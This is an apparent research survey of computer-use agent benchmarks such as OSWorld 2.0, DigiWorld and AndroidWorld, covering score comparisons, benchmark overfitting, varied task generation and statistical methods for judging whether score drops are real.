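| Claude Opus 5, lower result | 31.4% | 68.3% | Snorkel AI |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 32.0% | 66.9% | Meta |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% | Anthropic, with modified tasks and grading |
| Claude Opus 5, higher result | 44.3% | 77.7% | Listed by Snorkel AI |
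| GPT-6 Astra | not given | 72.6% | OpenAI, on a subset of tasks |

The 62.6% is OpenAI's own partial score for GPT-5.6 Sol, almost the same as in Snorkel AI's run. The 73.0% is the partial score for Sai, an agent from Simular, which completed only 28.3% of the tasks in full. The choice of score can change how agents rank. Sai is ahead of the lower Claude Opus 5 result on partial credit but behind it on completed tasks.

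On 5 December 2026, Claude Opus 5 led Snorkel AI's board with 44.33%. The board also lists a score of 31.43% for the same model at the same effort level, with no explanation for the 13-point difference. The higher score doesn't correspond to a whole number of tasks out of 108, but it matches 43 out of 97, so the run may have left some tasks unscored. Even the lower score is well above the launch result, so agents have improved quickly at long workflows.

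Agents may also start to adapt to OSWorld 2.0. In a talk published by Snorkel AI, Mengqi Yuan of XLANG Lab said that the team had released all the tasks, the code for the 31 simulated websites and a set of recorded runs. The benchmark was new to every agent in June, but a model trained in the autumn could have learned from this material.

### How the scaffold and settings affect new benchmarks

A new benchmark usually has no settled way of running an agent, which makes early comparisons unreliable. On OSWorld 2.0, for example, GPT-5.5 had a partial score of 46.7% and Claude Opus 4.7 had 20.3% with a limit of 150 steps. With 500 steps, they were almost level, at 49.5% and 49.1%. The lower limit reduced Opus 4.7's score much more because it had to use a separate step for each action, while GPT-5.5 could carry out several actions in one step.

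When Opus 4.7 could also combine actions, it completed 18.2% of the same tasks instead of 13.9%, but its partial score hardly changed.

Other groups change the tools. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) gives its agent a command line as well as the mouse and keyboard actions that XLANG Lab's main tests rely on. The paper also uses one model, Qwen3.7-Plus, as the agent, the simulated user and the judge for the parts of the grading that need a model. XLANG Lab used Claude Sonnet 4.6 for the last two roles. The model's judgements make up only 11.5% of the total score, but a more helpful simulated user could make a task easier.

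Some groups also leave out tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 72.6% on 82 of the 108 tasks, a subset that works without internet access. Claude Opus 5 scored 70.2% on the same subset, so Astra's lead is small. Claude Fable 5.1's partial score of 77.9% does not show that it beats Astra, because Anthropic used modified tasks and grading.

### OSWorld-Pro and Computer Agent Arena

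The score of 75.7% on OSWorld-Pro, compared with 83.4% on OSWorld-Verified, reflects a change in scoring. An agent can lose points under new scoring rules without doing anything differently, so the drop isn't evidence of overfitting. OSWorld-Pro also doesn't test whether skills carry over to new tasks.

In Computer Agent Arena, also from XLANG Lab, users rather than benchmark designers set the tasks. Each user watches two anonymous agents attempt a task and votes for the better one. Developers can't tune their agents to these tasks in advance because they don't know what users will ask for.

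The project's analysis of about 2,200 votes on 12 agents found that some rankings were the reverse of those on static benchmarks such as OSWorld. The reversals could be a sign of overfitting, but votes also measure something different from what a checker measures. Users cared most about whether the agent got the task right, but they also preferred agents that communicated well and corrected their own mistakes. An agent could therefore move up or down the ranking without being any better or worse at completing new tasks. This makes the Arena good evidence of which agents people like to use, but weaker evidence of why OSWorld ranks them differently.

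### What happened when researchers remade ImageNet and GSM8K

Other fields have had the same problem with popular tests. ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs that researchers used for years to compare image-recognition models. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Benjamin Recht and colleagues built a new test set, following the original procedure as closely as they could. The models' accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new set.

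The models' ranking stayed largely the same, however, and a gain on the old test usually came with a slightly larger gain on the new one. If years of tuning to the old test had caused the drop, the best and most recent models should have lost more of their advantage. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were probably a little harder. They could turn an average drop of about 12 points into a gain of about 2 just by choosing photographs whose labels more people had agreed with.

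GSM8K is a set of school maths problems for language models. In 2024, Hugh Zhang and colleagues created GSM1k, a set of roughly a thousand new problems, for *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They matched these to GSM8K's problems in several ways, including how often people solved them and how many steps the solutions needed.

Some model families lost up to about 8 points on the new problems, with drops at almost every model size, while frontier models lost little or nothing. Models that were better at reproducing GSM8K's problems also tended to lose more, which suggests that they had seen some of those problems in training. Even the overfitted models could solve many of the new problems.

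The agents' results on OpenComputer at first resemble those of the image models. The seven models' scores on OSWorld-Verified and OpenComputer have a rank correlation of 0.86, where 1 would mean the same order. Gains on OSWorld-Verified also tend to come with larger gains on OpenComputer. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi K2.6 drop by 7 to 14 points, which is no more than the ImageNet drop. Slightly harder photographs could explain the ImageNet drop.

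But GSM1k is the better comparison overall. Frontier models do about as well on new Linux tasks as the leading agents do on OSWorld, while GUI-OWL's score drops much more than those of other models its size. Sonnet and Kimi score almost the same on OSWorld but differ on both new benchmarks. One would expect this if some models had adapted to OSWorld more than others.

The evidence that GUI-OWL overfits to OSWorld is much weaker than the evidence of overfitting on maths problems. Hugh Zhang and colleagues used maths problems of matched difficulty and tested several sizes of model from each family. The evidence on GUI-OWL comes from a single model, on tasks that no one has shown to be as easy for people as OSWorld's. A better test would be to run several sizes of GUI-OWL on OS-Omni's Linux tasks, each with the scaffold that produced its OSWorld score. If they scored well below other models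 with the same OSWorld scores, harder tasks would no longer be a convincing explanation for the drop.

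## How to build tests that vary from run to run

A new set of tasks stops being a good check for overfitting once developers start training on it, and somebody then has to write another. One way to avoid this is to have software generate new task details for each run. An agent might have to send 50 dollars to Alice in one run and 200 dollars to Bob in the next, from a different account and in a dark theme. D'Oro and colleagues built their phone benchmark DigiWorld this way, which is why their replay script failed on it despite matching Claude on OSWorld.

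### Five design principles

D'Oro and colleagues propose five principles for such benchmarks, with initials that spell PRISM.

| Principle | Requirement | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Privileged verification | The checker reads the application's internal data | A judge that sees only screenshots passes work that merely looks finished |
| Realistic environments | The applications look and work like real ones | Agents do well on toy programs but badly in real use |
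| Integrity-checked configurations | Software confirms that each generated task is possible, consistent and not already done | Impossible or already solved tasks distort the score |
| Sandboxed execution | The test needs no outside services and can be reset to any chosen state | Results change because a website has changed |
| Multifactorial variability | Data, appearance and starting screen vary independently | An agent passes by repeating memorised actions |

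Integrity checks become more important as a benchmark varies more, because a small team can inspect 369 start states by hand but not several million. Variation also changes the role of sandboxing. OSWorld uses it to return each task to the same state every time, whereas DigiWorld uses it to let testers choose a different state for each run and recreate that state exactly.

None of the ten other benchmarks that D'Oro and colleagues rated meets all five principles. They gave OSWorld only partial credit for integrity checks and none for variability. OpenApps varies appearance and content, but it has no automatic integrity checks and received only partial credit for realism.

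The researchers wrote the rating scale themselves and gave full marks only to DigiWorld. Its realism rating is debatable. They marked OpenApps down because its apps are purpose-built and don't copy real products, but DigiWorld's apps are also purpose-built, though they have more features.

### From template to test

One DigiWorld scenario is the template `Send $<amount> to <recipient>`. The software fills in the blanks to create instances such as "Send $50 to Alice", then combines each instance with a data profile, a theme and a starting screen. A data profile is a complete database for the app, with its own user, contacts and history. One profile might contain three contacts and another fifty, so a tap recorded on Alice's name in one profile could land on somebody else in another.

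Many of these combinations wouldn't work. Alice might be missing from the contacts, or the user might have only 30 dollars. DigiWorld filters out such cases before testing any agent.

The software first makes sure that the task refers to things that exist. Some tasks need extra records, such as an email for the agent to find. The software fills in placeholders in these records from the chosen profile, so that the email comes from one of the user's actual contacts. In the payment app, one placeholder stands for an amount that is always below the user's balance.

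Next, the software checks whether each instance is feasible for each profile. For example, a user must have at least 200 dollars to send 200 dollars. Other rules set a minimum or maximum number of records. A task that adds an address, for instance, may require a profile with fewer than three saved addresses.

Finally, DigiWorld runs the task's checker on the starting state and discards the combination if the checker passes before the agent has done anything.

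These filters confirm that the data allow the task, but not that anyone can complete it through the app's screens. Shen and colleagues pair each OS-Omni task with a reference version, which they use to test the setup, the checker and the task's feasibility.

To run a test, DigiWorld loads the chosen database and starting screen onto an emulated phone. The agent sees screenshots and can tap, type and scroll, but it can't access the database directly. When the agent stops, the checker compares the database with its starting state and looks for the expected change, in this case a new payment of the right amount to the right person. Without this comparison, the checker could credit the agent with a 50-dollar payment that Alice received before the test.

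In some tasks, the agent has to answer a question instead, such as what the account balance is. The checker takes the correct answer from the same database and accepts numbers and dates in different formats.

DigiWorld has 15 apps, including ones for banking, email, shopping and booking flights. They contain 387 scenarios, 83 of which combine several steps from simpler tasks. Filling in the blanks in these scenarios gives more than 4,300 instances. Each app also has about ten data profiles, ten themes and ten starting screens, which makes roughly 4.3 million possible configurations. More than 3.2 million of them are valid, or over 8,000 per scenario, so the integrity checks probably removed about a quarter.

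### How much each change matters

To measure the effect of a theme, D'Oro and colleagues compare matched pairs of configurations. Both configurations in a pair have the same instance, data profile and starting screen, and only the theme differs. If an agent sends 50 dollars to Alice in 80% of attempts in a light theme and 65% in a dark one, the difference is 0.15. The researchers average the size of this difference over $n$ pairs:

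$$\text{MAD} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left|p_j - p'_j\right|$$

Here $p_j$ and $p'_j$ are the two success rates in pair $j$. The same method works for instances, data profiles and starting screens.

For the three frontier models they tested, the average differences were between 0.09 and 0.21, and no single kind of change always mattered most. These are the results for Claude Opus 4.6:

| What changed | Average over the 15 apps | Lowest app | Highest app |
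|---|---|---|---|
| Instance (amounts, names, items) | 0.186 | 0.083 | 0.346 |
| Data profile | 0.171 | 0.073 | 0.300 |
| Theme | 0.161 | 0.051 | 0.308 |
| Starting screen | 0.144 | 0.061 | 0.246 |

The results differ much more between apps than between kinds of change. Changing the theme made six times as much difference in the video app as in one of the shopping apps.

These numbers average the size of the differences regardless of direction, so a theme that helps on half the tasks and hurts equally on the other half can have a large average difference without changing the overall score. Claude's 16-point difference therefore doesn't mean that a new theme lowers its success rate by 16 points.

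Chance also inflates the measured differences. If an agent had a 90% chance of success in both themes, its measured success rates would still differ by about 0.15 on average with three attempts per theme, and by just under 0.08 with 20. D'Oro and colleagues describe their experiment as using 20 rollouts per configuration, but their statistical appendix refers to three. There, they attribute almost all the variation between configurations of the same scenario to chance and estimate that the true standard deviation is only about 0.05. The real effects are therefore probably smaller than the table suggests. The failure of the replay script is stronger evidence that varying the configurations is worthwhile.

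### What fresh values leave unchanged

A simpler approach is to vary only the details of the task. *AndroidWorld* (Rawles, Clinckemaillie et al., 2024) has 116 task templates for 20 real Android apps. A random seed, a number that fixes all the random choices, determines the names, dates and other values in each task. The setup and the checker use the same values. For example, the checker for a calendar task searches the phone's data for an event with the title and time the agent was given.

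Changing a test's values from run to run prevents an agent from passing by repeating an old answer, and it often breaks recorded clicks. It also makes the result less dependent on one lucky or unlucky choice of values. An early agent scored 27.6%, 26.3% and 33.2% with three different seeds. When a few tasks were each run 20 times, the agent always failed to add an expense with a fixed seed but succeeded fairly often with a new seed each time.

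A varying test can become a fixed one if its seed is published. Rawles and colleagues used seed 30 for their main results, and if everyone else did too, every agent would face the same 116 tasks. Dong and colleagues recommend seeded variation because testers can replay it exactly and so give every agent the same conditions. To keep the tasks new as well, testers can use seeds that weren't used to develop the agent.

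In *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?*, Favreau, Lo and colleagues (2026) improved their phone agent over 27 rounds of changes using one group of seeds, then tested it on three others chosen in advance. The agent succeeded in 98.0% of rollouts. (The 100% in the paper's title is the share of tasks it solved at least once in three attempts.) This is good evidence that the agent hadn't memorised particular names and dates, but the 116 templates were the same ones used in development.

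The initial version had scored 83.2% on two of the development seeds, so the gain was about 15 points. The same changes added only 7.1 points on MobileMiniWoB++, a set of short web tasks not used in development. Some of the gain on AndroidWorld may therefore be specific to AndroidWorld's templates. The evidence is weak, because the two benchmarks have very different tasks and, given the margin of error, the smaller gain could be anywhere from about zero to 15 points.

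The agent's rules show how this kind of overfitting could happen. Favreau and colleagues disclose that certain wording triggers some of them, such as a request to delete something or to record a route through several places. Under another rule, the agent includes items that fall exactly on a limit unless the task contains the word "strictly". In one AndroidWorld template, the agent must find the first calendar event after a given time, and it can pass only if it counts an event that starts at exactly that time. The initial version of the agent also passed this task in both its runs, so the agent may not have needed the rule. But if an agent did learn such a quirk from the template, changing the dates would not reveal the overfitting, because every version of the task has the same quirk.

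By 9 November 2026, the public AndroidWorld leaderboard listed five systems at 100%, while people score 80%. According to a note there, the models behind one of the five were trained on AndroidWorld tasks. Filling the task templates with new values doesn't remove the benefit of such training. The phone agent in *DeltaReplay* also did much better when it had records of another task from the same template.

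DigiWorld varies more than AndroidWorld, so an agent can't rely on a familiar screen or set of contacts. But all 3.2 million configurations come from 387 scenarios in the same 15 apps. An agent could learn where the "send" button is in DigiWorld's payment app, and what the confirmation page looks like, without getting better at using a real payment app.

*AndroidReality* (2026) extends AndroidWorld by disturbing the phone's state, the way the phone responds and the agent's actions. AndroidWorld's own seeds change only the task's values and the matching start state, so *AndroidReality* is a broader test of robustness. Its goals still come from AndroidWorld.

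### More rollouts and imitation apps

Running each of DigiWorld's 387 scenarios 20 times takes 7,740 rollouts per model, about 21 times as many as a single run through OSWorld. D'Oro and colleagues estimate that this takes a few hours if many rollouts run in parallel. They argue against a smaller test on one fixed configuration, because even a very precise result would describe only that configuration. A random sample of the 3.2 million configurations is enough to estimate the average.

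The imitation apps are a more serious limitation. The researchers needed apps whose data, theme and opening screen they could set at will, and commercial banking or shopping apps don't allow that. AndroidWorld uses real apps, but mostly open-source ones that store their data on the phone and need no login. That excludes most apps people use to spend money or talk to each other, which are the kind DigiWorld imitates. A developer who cares about such apps could use DigiWorld to find weaknesses and then test the agent on fewer tasks in the real apps.

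### Private and replaced tasks

Keeping tasks secret also prevents developers from training on them, even if the tasks never vary. *AI Agents That Matter* (2024) found that several general-purpose agent benchmarks had no secret held-out set and had announced no plans for one. It also distinguishes held-out tasks that resemble the public ones from those that differ in kind. If a private set contains only new versions of public templates, an agent that has overfitted to the templates will do well on it too.

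*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) combines private tasks with regular replacement. Experts in fields such as finance, engineering and radiology contributed the benchmark's long professional tasks, which run on Linux and Windows computers. Of the 1,490 tasks at launch, 150 were public, 1,017 were private and 323 were awaiting a final quality check. The team plans to periodically replace public tasks with private ones, while experts continue to add new tasks.

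Replacing published tasks limits how long memorising them helps, but it also uses up the private tasks. If the team replaced all 150 public tasks each time, the 1,017 private ones would last fewer than seven rounds without new contributions. Developers could also keep adapting to the general style of the tasks, since the replacements come from the same process.

Keeping test tasks secret doesn't fully prevent overfitting. To test a commercial model, testers usually have to send the tasks and screenshots to the company that runs it, and trust the company not to train on this data. A developer can also overfit to tasks it has never seen by submitting many versions of an agent and keeping the one that scores best on the private tasks. Limiting the number of submissions would reduce this second problem.

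The public and private tasks in *Agents' Last Exam* aren't equally hard, which makes it difficult to detect overfitting from a lower score on the private ones. Sun and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.7, in Anthropic's Claude Code scaffold, on the public set and on the full pool. Its pass rates across subject areas had a correlation of 0.89 between the two, but it did better on the full pool because the public set includes all the tasks in the hardest tier. An agent that had memorised some public tasks might therefore still score lower on the public set than on the full pool.

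Outsiders also can't inspect private tasks for mistakes. Users found about 300 problems in OSWorld largely because they could read its files and watch their own agents fail. *Agents' Last Exam* has experts review the reference answers and scoring rules instead, but a few reviewers are unlikely to find everything that hundreds of users would. Independent auditors with access to the private tasks would help, as would publishing each task in full once it is no longer in use.

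Replacing tasks makes scores harder to compare over time. Suppose the maintainers replace a third of a benchmark, and an agent's success rate on the new tasks is 15 points lower than on the old ones. Its total score falls by 5 points even though the agent hasn't changed. Maintainers can correct for this by keeping some tasks the same or by running older agents on the new set. Running older agents is expensive for long tasks, which cost 3 to 10 dollars per run in *Agents' Last Exam*, and impossible once a company has withdrawn the old model. Dong and colleagues recommend giving the tasks, the environment and the checkers a common version number, so readers can at least see which scores are comparable.

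### Varying tests on the desktop

DigiWorld runs only on Android, and D'Oro and colleagues expect a desktop version to take significant engineering work. Several desktop projects from 2026 do part of what DigiWorld does.

In *Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use* (2026), researchers excluded 37 OSWorld tasks as infeasible and had a language model propose variants of the other 332. All 332 could begin from a different start state, but only 93 could take new values, such as a different file name or number. The main obstacle was that the checkers for 161 of the other 239 tasks compare the agent's work with a stored reference file, which the researchers couldn't regenerate. After a manual review, they kept 40 groups of tasks with new values and 35 with new start states, each with about three variants. A new start state can make an agent that replays recorded clicks fail, but an agent that remembers the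 menu route can still succeed.

*MacAgentBench* (2026), which tests agents on Apple computers, expands 169 tasks into 676 by using four versions of each. For example, a task to create a note called "Meeting Notes" might change to creating one called "Project Summary" with different text. The setup and checker are changed to match, and a language model rewords the instructions. An agent that can solve only one of the four versions probably depends on details that shouldn't matter. But the 676 tasks are a fixed list, so a developer could train on all of them.

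*ChainWorld* (2026) makes longer tasks by joining existing OSWorld tasks and reusing their checkers. An agent can't complete a chain by replaying the solution to one task, but it will have an advantage if it has memorised the individual tasks. A chain is therefore a better test of whether an agent can keep track of a long job than of whether it has seen OSWorld before.

*OpenComputer* goes further, because its software can generate new goals for real desktop programs. Each goal is proposed before it is compared with what the existing checkers can test, so the tasks aren't limited to outcomes that are easy to check. If a goal needs a new kind of check, an AI agent writes one. The 1,000 published tasks are fixed, like OSWorld's, but testers could use the same process to produce a new set for each evaluation. They would then have to make sure each set was about as hard as the last.

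Unlike DigiWorld, none of these projects varies the data, appearance and starting screen of each task independently. This seems feasible for many office tasks without imitation apps. In the slide-duplication task, a script could create a new presentation for every run, choose a theme and ask for copies of the last two, three or four slides. The checker would have to compute the correct result from the new presentation, since it couldn't use a stored reference file. It could then also accept both possible slide orders.

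## How to tell a real drop from chance

A desktop test that changes its files and themes from run to run would prevent an agent from passing by replaying recorded clicks, but it would also make scores vary more. If an agent scores 80% on the familiar test and 76% on the new one, the four-point drop may be real, or it may disappear when someone runs the tests again.

Chance can affect the comparison in four ways. The agent doesn't behave identically on every run, even from the same start state. The benchmark's designers chose a few hundred tasks, and an equally good set of other tasks would have given a different score. If the test varies its conditions, the agent may happen to get an easy theme or a hard one. If researchers trained the agent, a second training run would have produced a somewhat different agent.

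### Repeated runs on the same tasks

Two runs can differ even if both start from the same restored virtual machine. *GUI-HARVEST* (2026), a paper on improving scaffolds automatically, mentions clocks, notifications and small delays in drawing a window as sources of variation. In one pair of runs, the agent took the same first four steps, diverged at the fifth and ended with opposite results. When each task was run three times, 11.8% to 20.4% of tasks, depending on the model, scored zero in some runs and above zero in others.

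Much of the change in individual task results between runs cancels out in the total score. In *ComponentBench* (2026), GPT-5.4 mini attempted 278 interface tasks twice. Its pass rate moved by about one percentage point, although roughly 9% of individual results changed.

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues ran three stronger agents on each OSWorld task three times. They then repeated the experiment with clearer instructions.

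| Agent | Average success, original | Solved all three times, original | Average success, clarified | Solved all three times, clarified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2% | 61.2% | 73.1% | 67.3% |
| Agent S3 with GPT-5 | 57.6% | 45.4% | 68.1% | 57.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 50.8% | 35.7% | 55.5% | 38.2% |

One original instruction asks the agent to add a note to a slide. Kimi added a comment, but the checker required speaker notes. To clarify such tasks, GPT-5 read each checker and added whatever the instruction had left out. The researchers compared results before and after these edits, reviewed the tasks whose results changed a lot, and corrected 25 of the 361 new instructions by hand. Twenty of these had made the task impossible, and five had revealed too much.

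The gains probably overstate the effect of ambiguity, because some of the improvement comes from easier tasks and from working around faulty checkers. A clarified task about the researcher Yann LeCun includes the URL of his Google Scholar profile, which saves the agent a search. In another task, the user wants five addresses but the checker accepts exactly three, so the new instruction specifies three.

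Random sampling, in which the model chooses among several likely next words, explains only part of the inconsistency. Turning it off raised the share of tasks that OpenCUA solved all three times from 12.5% to 18.0%, but lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's share from 22.2% to 16.6%.

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues also changed the wallpaper, pointer size, dock position, icons and time zone. They compared three ordinary runs with a set of one ordinary run and two altered ones. The share of tasks that Claude solved in all three runs fell from 61.2% to 55.7%, more than chance would easily explain. GPT-5's share fell from 45.4% to 41.6%, which could be chance, and Kimi's hardly changed.

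Newer agents can be much steadier. In *cua-speedrun*, Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-6 Astra five times on each of 50 OSWorld tasks. It got full credit every time on 42 tasks, four times on two and never on the other six. Its average score, including partial credit, was 90.8%, with a standard deviation of 1.8 points between runs. The researchers had excluded tasks that depend on the internet, which removes one source of variation. Steadiness also doesn't show where the ability came from, since an agent that had memorised the tasks could be just as consistent.

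### Training the same agent again

Researchers who train an agent often report a single training run, which can be misleading. In *Teach it to stop, not just to click*, Sahu and Pandey (2026) trained Holo3-35B-A3B, one of the models on the OSWorld-Verified board, to correct particular mistakes on copies of websites. One mistake was failing to click the "Remote" filter on a job site. They trained the model five times and tested it on saved screenshots where that click was the right action. The five resulting models clicked correctly on 81%, 24%, 86%, 0% and 76% of the screenshots. An earlier draft of the paper had reported no successes in 14 cases and concluded that training couldn't fix the mistake.

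To find out why results varied, Sahu and Pandey collected three separate batches of training data and trained the model eight times on each. On the hardest task, the choice of batch accounted for 48% of the variance and the random seed for no more than 10%. Most of the rest came from differences between runs that neither the batch nor the seed explained. They estimate that a single run has about a 30% chance of failing almost completely, but the estimate is based on only ten runs.

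Scoring the same trained model again added almost no variation. The model was responding to fixed screenshots, so this doesn't contradict the OSWorld results. On a live desktop, one different click can change everything the agent sees afterwards.

Sahu and Pandey also calculate that with this much variation, 33% to 44% of single-run comparisons would show a real improvement of 7.7 points as a decline. That figure shouldn't be applied to OSWorld, because it is based on how reliably a model learned one kind of click, and an average over hundreds of tasks should vary less. Still, a change of one or two points after training, like GRPO's small losses on unseen OSWorld tasks, is weak evidence of a real change until someone repeats the training.

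### The range around a single score

For an agent with success rate $S$ on $N$ tasks, the usual 95% interval is

$$S \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{S(1-S)}{N}}.$$

At 80% on 361 tasks, the square root is 0.021, so the interval is about 4 points either way, from 76% to 84%.

This interval is calculated as if OSWorld's 361 tasks were a random sample from a large pool of similar tasks. They weren't chosen that way, but the interval still gives a rough idea of how much the score might change with another such set. Someone who cares only about these 361 tasks needs a different interval, based on repeated runs. *When Pair Count Is Not the Sample Size* (2026) recommends that researchers state which of the two they mean and what they treat as sampled.

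The two kinds of uncertainty can be separated. If the agent solves task $i$ with probability $p_i$ and attempts every task $R$ times, the variance of its score is approximately

$$\frac{1}{N}\left[\operatorname{Var}(p_i) + \frac{\operatorname{mean}\big(p_i(1-p_i)\big)}{R}\right].$$

$\operatorname{Var}(p_i)$ measures how much the tasks differ in difficulty for this agent. More rollouts shrink only the part that is divided by $R$.

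GPT-6 Astra earned full credit in 87.2% of its rollouts. If its 50 tasks were a random sample, the standard error would be about 4.7 points for a single run and about 4.6 for five runs. Repeating the test therefore gives a precise score for those 50 tasks but hardly any more information about similar ones.

Aggarwal and colleagues chose the 50 tasks from a set of 295 to represent the whole. To test their method, they left out one model at a time, chose tasks using the others, and compared the missing model's score on the subset with its score on the full set. The average error was 2.2 points with 50 tasks, but 4.4 with 49 and 4.2 with 51. The low error at 50 looks partly due to luck, so it is probably safer to assume an error of about 4 points.

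A small new test also makes a gap hard to detect. In OS-Omni, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 41 of the 48 new Linux tasks, or 85%. Suppose an agent scored 86% on OSWorld's 361 tasks and 85% on those 48. The 95% confidence interval for the difference would extend almost 11 points either way, so the true drop could still be ten points.

### Three rollouts with the same result

The usual formula is unreliable when an agent has attempted a task only a few times. If all three rollouts pass, $S$ is 1 and $S(1-S)$ is 0, so the interval runs from 100% to 100%. If all three fail, it runs from 0% to 0%. Yet an agent that succeeds only half the time has a one in eight chance of passing all three.

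D'Oro and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval instead. With success rate $\hat p$ in $R$ rollouts and $z = 1.96$, it is

$$\frac{2R\hat p + z^2 \;\pm\; z\sqrt{z^2 + 4R\,\hat p\,(1-\hat p)}}{2\,(R+z^2)}.$$

The usual formula estimates the effect of chance from the observed success rate, so the estimate is zero when that rate is 0% or 100%. Wilson's method tests each possible true rate and keeps those that fit the observed result reasonably well.

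| Result | Usual interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 3 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 56% |
| 2 of 3 | 13% to 120% | 21% to 94% |
| 3 of 3 | 100% to 100% | 44% to 100% |

With 361 tasks the choice hardly matters. At 80%, the Wilson interval is 75.6% to 83.8%, compared with 75.9% to 84.1%.

D'Oro and colleagues compared the usual 95% interval with the Wilson interval in a simulation based on DigiWorld results, where most configurations had passed every time or failed every time. With three rollouts, the usual interval contained the true success rate only 25% of the time, while the Wilson interval did so about 95% of the time. The 25% figure depends on the assumption that every task has some chance of passing and some chance of failing. For a configuration that had failed all three times, they assumed an average true success rate of 12.5%. If some tasks can never be passed, the usual interval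 of 0% to 0% is correct for them.

### The hierarchical bootstrap

A Wilson interval describes one configuration of one task. A score for a whole benchmark like DigiWorld combines many rollouts, configurations, scenarios and apps. Results that share a scenario tend to be alike, so a researcher learns less from twenty attempts at sending money to Alice than from one attempt at each of twenty different tasks.

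The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing new samples from the results already collected. D'Oro and colleagues use a hierarchical version that follows the structure of the benchmark:

1. Within each app, draw scenarios at random until there are as many as before. Each draw is from the full list, so some scenarios appear twice and others not at all.
2. For each chosen scenario, draw again in the same way from the task values, data profiles, themes and starting screens that were tested.
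3. For each resulting configuration, draw from its recorded rollouts.
4. Average the results within each app, then average the apps to get one simulated score.
5. Repeat this 1,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the scores.

The 15 apps stay fixed because the designers chose them on purpose. The interval therefore accounts for the variation from using other scenarios in the same apps, but not from using other apps. On a benchmark with no varied conditions, such as OSWorld, step 2 does not apply.

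D'Oro and colleagues tested whether this resampling was necessary by simulating 200 experiments in which they knew the true score. A 95% interval should contain that score in about 95% of experiments. When they resampled only the rollouts, the interval contained it in 17%. Resampling configurations as well raised this to 56%, and also resampling scenarios raised it to 95%.

A rough calculation shows why the narrowest version fails so badly. Each simulated experiment had 120 scenarios with 81 rollouts each, or 9,720 rollouts in all. If the rollouts were independent, the standard error would be at most half a point. But the scenarios' success rates had a standard deviation of about 25 points, so the choice of 120 scenarios alone adds a standard error of $25/\sqrt{120}$, or about 2.3 points.

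The 17% doesn't hold for all computer-use tests. In another simulation, where scenarios differed much less, resampling only the rollouts gave 60% coverage. The full method gave 100%, so its intervals were wider than necessary.

The choice of interval also affected comparisons between real models. In three of DigiWorld's apps, the difference between Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro was significant under the usual formula but not under the bootstrap. Over the whole benchmark, the two models' intervals overlapped broadly, and GPT-5.4 was clearly behind both.

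### Comparing results task by task

A perturbed variant keeps the original goals, so researchers can compare an agent's results on each task. In this invented example, an agent attempts 361 tasks once in their original form and once in the variant:

| | Passes the variant | Fails the variant |
|---|---|---|
| Passes the original | 235 | 45 |
| Fails the original | 15 | 66 |

The agent passes 280 tasks on the original and 250 on the variant. It fails 45 tasks on the variant that it passed on the original, and passes 15 that it had failed, so its score drops by 30 tasks, or 8.3 percentage points.

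McNemar's test uses only the 60 tasks where the result changed. Some changes are normal even when an agent repeats the same test, but about as many should go one way as the other. With $b$ losses and $c$ gains, the statistic is

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(45-15)^2}{45+15} = 15.$$

If the two versions were equally hard for the agent, a value above 3.84 would occur by chance less than 5% of the time, and a value of 15 or more about once in 10,000 times. The 95% interval for the drop is about 4 to 12 points.

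The two scores' separate intervals, roughly 73% to 82% and 64% to 74%, overlap slightly even though the difference is well supported, so comparing them by eye would be misleading. The paired test is more sensitive because the 301 tasks with unchanged results don't add noise to the comparison.

The result is strong evidence of a real difference between the two test conditions, but it doesn't show whether the cause is overfitting, extra difficulty, a stricter checker or a slower server.

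*Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* (2026), a study of programs that fix software bugs, notes that McNemar's test also doesn't measure how much the results would differ in a second run. With several rollouts per task, researchers can compare the number of successes on each task using Wilcoxon's signed-rank test, as Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues did, or use a paired bootstrap. *GraSP* (2026) describes a bootstrap that draws runs and then tasks at random, and always compares the two methods on the same draw.

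Even a paired comparison can have a wide margin of error. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) reports two runs of an unchanged agent on the same customer-service tasks, three days apart. The success rate didn't change, but the 95% interval for the difference still extended about 7 points either way.

Detecting small differences can take many runs. According to an analysis of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, cited in *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), detecting a 2-point gain takes about 9 runs and a 1-point gain about 36. Detecting a gain half as large requires halving the standard error, which takes four times as many runs.

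Testing many variants creates the opposite risk, of finding differences that aren't there. AgentHijack tested nine models under nine disturbances, which makes 81 comparisons. If none of the disturbances had any effect, about four would pass a 5% significance test by chance. Researchers can avoid this by requiring stronger evidence when they make more comparisons, as *GraSP* does for its six comparisons.

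### What a report of a generalisation gap must state

A reader needs enough detail to rule out the simpler explanations for a gap:

- the version of each benchmark, the date of the test and any tasks left out
- the model, the scaffold and how much reasoning the model was set to do
- the step limit, and whether a step can contain several actions
- the allowed actions, including whether the agent could run code or open a terminal
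- the number of rollouts per task, and whether the score is an average, the result of choosing among attempts or pass@k
- any overlap between the test and the training data, including similar tasks and any use of test scores to choose prompts or checkpoints
- the success rate on both tests, with an interval for the difference and a statement of what it covers

The reasoning setting is easy to overlook. In Aggarwal and colleagues' tests, Gemini 3 Flash Preview with the same scaffold scored 33.6% on the 50 OSWorld tasks at low reasoning effort and 57.6% at medium effort.

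All these settings should be the same on both tests, apart from any change that the variant is meant to study. Researchers often run an agent on their own new test and take its OSWorld score from a leaderboard or the developer's announcement. The gap between the two scores then also reflects any differences in scaffold, step limit and reasoning effort. Researchers can often afford to run the familiar test themselves. GPT-6 Astra cost Aggarwal and colleagues about 53 cents per OSWorld task at low effort, so a run of all 361 tasks would cost about $190.
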